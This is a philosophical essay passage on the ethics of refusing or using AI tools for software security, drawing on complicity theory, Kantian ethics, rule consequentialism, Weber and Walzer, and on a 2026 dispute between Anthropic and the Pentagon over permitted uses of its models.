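A hobby programmer who gives a program away has usually promised nothing, and the licence normally says that the program comes without warranty. A company that builds the program into its products without asking can't give the programmer a duty to maintain it just by relying on it. But the programmer still has more reason than a stranger to fix a flaw in the program, because they helped create the danger. In the same way, someone who digs a pit on common land has more reason than a passer-by to cover it, even if they put up a warning sign.

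That seems enough to require a clear notice about the policy and a way for others to receive the reports, but not years of unpaid work with a tool the programmer finds objectionable. The duty is stronger if the programmer recommends the program to hospitals or takes money to support it.

Williams's defence of George helps the programmer more than the officer. His essay on self-indulgence sets aside people acting in a public capacity, since others may trust them to achieve results that involve distasteful acts. But he also thought it was bad faith to suppose that a role could define all of a person's responsibilities. If a programmer could fix a flaw by changing one line and knew that attackers were using it, "It isn't my job" would be a feeble answer.

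### Complicity in how a tool was made

Abstainers often say that using AI would make them complicit in the copying or underpaid work that went into it. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the physician and ethicist Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin define complicity as contributing to someone else's wrong. A person is complicit if they contribute voluntarily and know, or are in a position to know, that they are contributing, even if they don't share the wrongdoer's purpose.

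Complicity in this sense comes in degrees and can be justified. After the Rwandan genocide in 1994, aid agencies fed refugees in camps controlled by people who had organised the killing and who took some of the aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left that November to avoid strengthening the organisers. Other agencies stayed because the refugees still needed food and medicine.

By this definition, using a model doesn't make anyone complicit in how its developers trained it, because nobody can contribute to something that is already finished. But paying for the model can contribute to training the next one, just as buying a stolen bicycle gives the thief a reason to steal another.

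A subscriber therefore contributes a little, and someone who downloads an open-weight model for free contributes less. A maintainer who reads a report that a stranger made with AI contributes almost nothing, unless the project pays for reports or advertises the model. The objection is weakest against reading these reports, and rejecting them can leave users exposed. It is much stronger against paying for a subscription, which some defenders can do without.

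A maintainer may still dislike benefiting from a wrong they did nothing to cause. This separate objection is understandable, but it is a weak reason to leave other people at risk, because refusing the benefit doesn't help the workers or authors who were wronged.

Tool makers bear more responsibility than users. Schummer (2018), in *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research*, argues that anyone who creates a new weapon shares responsibility for every foreseeable use of it by anyone. He includes research that people call defensive. In the First World War, for example, soldiers wore gas masks partly so that they could advance into ground their own side had gassed. A new poison made for protective research is also a new weapon, and knowledge of how to make it tends to leak.

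Schummer answers the excuse that somebody else would have done it with the example of a man lying unconscious in the street with money in his hand. A thief who takes the money can't excuse himself by saying that the next passer-by would have taken it. The example is right about theft, but it doesn't show whether taking the money is wrong. A passer-by who takes it to keep it from thieves, and later returns it, has done nothing wrong. George's older colleague wants him to take the job for a similar reason, though George would still have to do some weapons research.

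Schummer also claims that utilitarians must condemn all weapons research. But he counts every future misuse of a weapon without subtracting the misuse that would have happened anyway, and he gives little weight to the harm that protective work might prevent. His argument is most convincing against people who create a new means of attack, which a maintainer who scans code with an existing model doesn't do.

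The gas mask does have an equivalent in computer security. An agency that repairs a flaw on its own computers and keeps the repair secret can attack others through the same flaw without fear of retaliation in kind. Publishing the repair removes that advantage.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US defence department use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), months of negotiations failed, and in March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. In August a judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed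 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It said AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which is caution about an unproven tool, and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, which is principled abstention. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. By Williams's standard, that is some evidence against self-indulgence, although a public stand on principle may also attract customers and staff.

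Hegseth and President Trump accused Anthropic of endangering American lives. Whether it did depends partly on whether another supplier would do what Anthropic refused. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the August order left the military free to choose another provider, but this doesn't show that one accepted the uses Anthropic refused. If a rival did so promptly with an equally good model, Anthropic's refusal prevented little surveillance and did little to weaken the military. If nobody did, it may have had a large effect on both. Critics who dismiss Anthropic's claim to have prevented surveillance because it is easy to replace can't also accuse it of endangering soldiers, unless they can show why the two uses differ.

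The appeals court's majority was more concerned about reliance. It accepted that the military had reason to fear "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. That is a good objection to limits that surprise a customer, but a much weaker one to limits that a supplier states before the customer depends on the model. Hugging Face had to find another model during a break-in, but a customer who knows the limits in advance can arrange for another supplier, as a hospital can when its security officer gives notice.

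## Moral rules when opponents do not keep them

Customers and enemies alike can plan around a supplier's limits if they know them. Anyone who keeps a moral rule that opponents ignore may give those opponents an advantage, and other people may be harmed as a result. Premise 5 therefore also depends on whether the opponents' conduct changes what the rule requires.

Philosophers usually approach this question through an example in which a murderer asks you where his intended victim is hiding, and you know. In a 1797 essay, Immanuel Kant held that if you can't avoid answering, you must tell the truth. Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant’s ‘murderer at the door’*, notes that the example was already a stock exercise in academic debates. Timmermann, who worked on Kant's essay for nearly 25 years, calls its main argument, that a right to lie would undermine contracts, "woefully inadequate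 philosophically".

### An ideal, and rules for dealing with evil

Kant stated his basic moral principle in several ways and believed they were equivalent. In *The Right to Lie*, Korsgaard (1986) argues that they lead to different conclusions about lying to the murderer.

The Formula of Universal Law forbids acting on a principle that you couldn't also will everyone to follow. Korsgaard takes this to rule out methods that would stop working if everybody used them. Borrowing money on a false promise to repay it fails this test, because if everyone did it, nobody would believe the promise. Most lies fail the test for the same reason. But this formula allows lying to a murderer who comes asking questions. He usually has to hide his purpose, so he assumes that you take him for an ordinary visitor. Even if everyone lied to murderers, he would still expect an honest answer from you, and the lie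 would still work.

The Formula of Humanity, which says never to treat people merely as means, is stricter. Korsgaard tests an action by asking whether the other person could possibly agree to it. Nobody can agree to be deceived, because a person who knows about a deception is no longer deceived. Kant also described a Kingdom of Ends, an ideal community in which everyone who contributes to a result has a chance to choose it and nobody lies, even to a murderer.

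Korsgaard's solution borrows from John Rawls, who separated the principles for a society in which everyone acts justly from those for one in which some people don't. In her version, the Formula of Humanity is an ideal to live by in daily life, but where living up to it would make you "a tool of evil", it becomes a goal to work towards. The Formula of Universal Law then sets a minimum that nobody may go below, however badly others behave. She points out that Kant reasoned this way about nations. He wanted lasting peace but didn't expect a country to let its enemies overrun it, so he drew up laws of war that kept peace as the aim.

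The ideal still guides people who depart from it. Korsgaard thinks it is better to knock the murderer down, if you can do so without seriously hurting him, than to lie to him, because lying interferes more directly with his reason. The ideal also explains why someone might regret a lie that was clearly justified. She also thinks her approach is more stable than the common view that people may break a rule when keeping it would have "very bad" consequences, because that view gives no reason why slightly bad consequences wouldn't be enough.

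Pruss (2000), in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, objects that the liar's principle is "lie to murderers", rather than "lie to people you think are murderers". A murderer knows he is one, so if everyone always lied to murderers, he would expect a lie and it would not work. Even the lenient formula would then forbid the lie. Pruss supports this reading with the example of a drug that cures one disease but kills people who have another that looks the same. Prescribing the drug to patients known to have the first disease is right, even though it would do more harm than good if every doctor gave it to everyone they thought they knew had the first disease.

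If Pruss is right, Korsgaard loses the contrast her theory started from. She could still have separate rules for dealing with evil, but her minimum standard would forbid the lie she wanted to allow.

Others deny that Kant's strictness about lying needs correcting. *Kant on Lying in Extreme Situations* (2023) argues that he allowed limited exceptions to other duties but had special reasons for allowing none to the duty not to lie. Virtue depends on being honest with oneself, and people are prone to deceive themselves about their motives, so someone who claims to be lying for a good cause may misjudge their real reason. The suspicion is reasonable, but if lying is a special case, this defence offers little support for an equally strict rule about software.

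Kant's younger contemporary Johann Gottlieb Fichte also forbade the lie, but he thought the householder had a third choice. According to *Getting at the Root of Evil* (Nisenbaum, 2025), Fichte wanted the householder to refuse to answer, urge the murderer to give up his plan, and risk their own life to defend the victim. He suspected that philosophers who saw no alternative to lying were worried about their own safety. Nisenbaum defends this advice only with qualifications, and admits that it can seem hopelessly naive if the visitor is a Nazi officer. Still, Fichte's householder shares the danger of keeping the rule, whereas in Kant's version the friend in hiding bears most of it.

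### A defender who thinks the tool is wrong

A maintainer might believe that in a just world nobody would train AI models on people's work without permission, yet face attackers who use such models. Under Korsgaard's approach, the maintainer could keep the belief and use a model for now, within limits that follow from the belief. They might use it only to find and check security flaws, choose a model trained with permission if one worked nearly as well, and support efforts to pay the people whose work was used.

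Scanning one's own code passes the Universal Law test and avoids Pruss's objection. Unlike a lie, which fails if the listener expects it, scanning works just as well when attackers know that every project does it.

However, the maintainer's position differs from the householder's. The murderer is trying to use the householder's honesty to find his victim, whereas most attackers have probably never heard of the maintainer's ban and benefit from it only because some flaws stay open longer.

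The other difference matters more. The householder lies to the murderer, whose own deception has put him in what Korsgaard calls a morally unprotected position. But the maintainer objects to harm to authors, who haven't attacked anyone, so Korsgaard's argument that people may resist lies with lies, and force with force, doesn't justify harming them. The argument is much more useful to a defender who has scruples about deceiving intruders, for example by planting fake files to waste their time.

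An exception for the maintainer has to be justified by weighing what users need against what the authors would lose. Reading a stranger's AI-made report is much easier to justify than paying for an AI subscription, because a maintainer who only reads the report is hardly complicit.

### When a good rule needs everyone to keep it

A similar problem arises for rule consequentialism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) gives trust as one of several reasons for preferring rules to case-by-case calculation. If people lied, stole or broke promises whenever they had convinced themselves it was for the best, others might stop trusting them. Philosophers disagree about whether trust would break down. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of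 Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, thinks it would, because people are biased towards themselves and underestimate the harm they do to others.

The difficulty lies in the word "generally". If everyone refused to use violence, there would be no wars and no need for armies, but if only nearly everyone refused, the few who didn't could take whatever they wanted. Under a theory in which the right rules are those that would work best if everyone kept them, pacifism might therefore be right even for people whose neighbours are about to invade.

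Brad Hooker would choose the rules that would do the most good if about 90% of people in each new generation took them to heart. The code must therefore include rules for dealing with the other 10%. He chose 90% as a compromise, high enough for the rules to belong to the whole society and low enough that rule-breakers are a serious problem. Michael Ridge objects that the figure is arbitrary, and that a code designed for 90% acceptance may work badly in a society where only 60% accept it. He would judge each code by its average expected results across every level of acceptance.

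In *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, Hooker and Fletcher (2008) reply that an average can mislead. In their example, one code scores 100 at each of three levels of acceptance. Another scores 323 if everyone accepts it and −10 at the two lower levels, for an average of 101. Ridge would have to prefer the second code, even if universal acceptance could never happen. Pacifism is much like the second code. But the example depends on using only three levels. If we average over every whole percentage from 1 to 100, the second code must score more than 10,990 at full acceptance to win, so the objection is weaker than it first appears.

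Their more useful reply is that only some rules, such as the rule against killing innocent people, hold whatever others do. Hooker's code also requires people to prevent disasters, even by breaking other rules, unless this would demand too great a sacrifice from them. To discourage free riding, it doesn't require "self-denying restraint" towards those who refuse to show it themselves.

People also can't stop helping just because they have done what would have been their share if everyone had helped. In one of Hooker's examples, ten people on a ship see ten others fall into the sea, and each could easily throw lifejackets. If nine of them do nothing, the tenth can't stop after throwing one. Similarly, a Linux distributor that can easily repair a dangerous flaw has a reason to do so even if the maintainers should have repaired it.

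The choice between Hooker's 90% and Ridge's average probably makes little difference for dual-use tools. If a million people could use a tool to attack others and 99.9% of them never would, 1,000 still might. A rule that protects people only if everybody keeps it fails at 99.9% compliance as well as at 60%, so both methods count against it. Either would probably favour a rule with an exception, such as refusing the tool unless refusal would lead to a disaster. The exception would cover a hospital's network, though perhaps not a minor flaw in a game.

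### Conviction, responsibility and dirty hands

The sociologist Max Weber described the same conflict in *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture he gave in Munich in 1919. Someone who follows an ethic of conviction does what is right and leaves the results to God, or blames bad ones on other people's wickedness. Someone who follows an ethic of responsibility has to answer for the foreseeable results, and can't assume that other people are good.

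Weber's example of the duty to tell the truth resembles unilateral restraint. After Germany's defeat in the First World War, some Germans published documents that incriminated their own government, without waiting for other countries to do the same. Weber thought this inflamed passions and obscured the truth, and that neutral investigators should have examined the evidence from every side.

A maintainer with an ethic of conviction might say, correctly, that attackers are to blame for attacks. A maintainer with an ethic of responsibility would still want to know how many attacks the ban makes possible. Weber thought a true politician needed both ethics, and he admired mature people who feel the weight of the consequences and still reach a point where they can do no other.

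In *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973), the American philosopher Michael Walzer imagined a politician who believes that torture is always wrong. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, and the politician orders the torture of their captured leader, who may know where the bombs are. Walzer thought a good politician might have to do this and would still be guilty of a serious wrong. He took as a model the assassins in a play by Albert Camus, who kill for justice and then accept their own execution, but he complained that usually nobody can punish politicians.

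Korsgaard's liar regrets having to depart from an ideal but has done the right thing, whereas Walzer's politician has done wrong and owes something for it. By Walzer's standard, a defender who uses a tool they think exploits authors should make amends as well as feel bad, perhaps by giving money to an authors' fund or backing a law that would require payment. But in his example, the same reasoning permits torturing the rebel, which many people would refuse to do whatever the danger.

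### Everyone can say the other side started it

Every side in a conflict can argue "They do it, so we must", because each can call itself the defender. In August 1914 the governments of Germany, Austria-Hungary, Russia, France and Britain all told their people that they were defending themselves or somebody else.

Pruss's distinction between murderers and people one thinks are murderers matters here, whether or not it is a good reading of Kant. People who follow a rule that allows a weapon only against aggressors have to rely on their own judgement of who the aggressors are. Suppose ten states agree to use a weapon only in reply to its use, and each has an independent 10% chance per year of wrongly concluding that an enemy has used it. The chance that at least one makes this mistake within a year is 65%. The bias Hooker describes would raise that chance, because a government that wants to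 use the weapon will find weak evidence persuasive. If all ten kept an absolute ban, none of these mistakes would set off an attack.

Some duties also remain when the enemy breaks them. Many states joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but reserved the right to reply in kind if an enemy broke it. By contrast, under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, an army's attacks on civilians don't release the other side from its own duties towards civilians. Britain reserved a right to retaliate in extreme cases, so even this rule isn't entirely independent of the enemy's conduct. But the principle is sound, because the duty is owed to the civilians, and an army can't forfeit their claim to protection.

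This applies to defenders who want to hit back at hackers. Attackers often work through computers they have hijacked, so a counterattack might disable a clinic's server. The attackers' crimes do not weaken the clinic's claim to be left alone.

Israel's Supreme Court took a similar view of interrogation. In 1999 it ruled that the security service had no legal authority to shake suspects or hold them in painful positions, even to prevent bombings. Aharon Barak, the court's president, acknowledged that the ruling would make the service's work harder. He wrote that a democracy must often fight with one hand tied behind its back but still has the upper hand, because the rule of law and individual liberty are part of its security. The court left open whether an interrogator on trial could plead necessity, and whether parliament might pass a law allowing such methods.

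The ruling came after interrogators had begun to use an emergency permission routinely. In 1987 a government commission had approved a moderate degree of physical pressure on suspects when interrogators needed information that could save lives. By the late 1990s B'Tselem, an Israeli human-rights group, estimated that interrogators were using such methods on most of the Palestinians they questioned. Walzer described a similar pattern in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He thought Britain could justify bombing German cities while a Nazi victory seemed close and Britain had no other way to strike back. But the bombing went on until 1945, and most of the German civilians it killed died after that danger had passed.

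A temporary exception for AI could become permanent more quietly. A project that stops reviewing code by hand gradually loses the people who know how, so giving up the tool gets harder each year. The maintainers could set the exception to expire on a fixed date unless they vote to renew it, but renewal can become a habit. Israel declared a state of emergency in 1948 and was still renewing it 75 years later.

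These are strong reasons for absolute limits on attacks but much weaker reasons for refusing defensive tools. The danger that people will abuse an exception depends on what it lets them do when they are mistaken. A government that replies with poison gas because it wrongly thinks it is under attack may kill thousands of people, while a maintainer who scans the project's code because they wrongly expect an attack has probably lost an afternoon of work.

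### Who pays for keeping the rule

Whether a rule should be absolute or fit present conditions depends partly on whether the act it forbids is wrong in itself or only because of its effects. It also depends on who is left worse off when the rule is kept, and whether they consented.

| Refusal | Why the act would be wrong | Who bears the cost of refusing | Did they consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pacifist won't fight off a mugger | In itself, according to the pacifist | The pacifist | Yes |
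| An army won't bomb civilians to shorten a war | In itself | Its own soldiers and citizens | Partly, through laws and elections |
| Kant's householder won't lie | In itself, according to Kant | Mostly the friend in hiding | No |
| A maintainer won't read AI-made reports, to avoid helping AI companies grow | For its effects | The program's users | Rarely |

An absolute ban makes little sense if the act is wrong only for its effects, because the effects change with what other people do. The maintainer in the table should be willing to reconsider once attackers have the same models and a ban does little to hold back the AI industry. Someone who thinks an act is wrong in itself has no such reason to reconsider, but they should check that they are refusing that act and not a different one, such as reading a bug report when their objection is to training a model on stolen books.

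The pacifist's refusal is the easiest to respect, because it harms nobody else. But the army example shows that a rule can bind even when following it harms people who never fully agreed to it. Breaking the rule would kill enemy civilians, who agreed to even less. The householder's case is the reverse, because telling the truth may get the friend killed, while lying only denies the murderer an honest answer. The maintainer is closer to the householder, since rejecting a valid report could expose thousands of users, while reading it does authors almost no harm.

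A strict refusal to use AI can sometimes be acceptable if the people it puts at risk consent. A club that runs its own server can vote to do without AI and accept the risk, provided a break-in would harm only its members. A hospital can't ask every future patient, but its board can decide on their behalf and answer for the result. A notice on a project's website establishes consent only from people who read it and could choose another program, which probably excludes most people who use stb_image inside another application.
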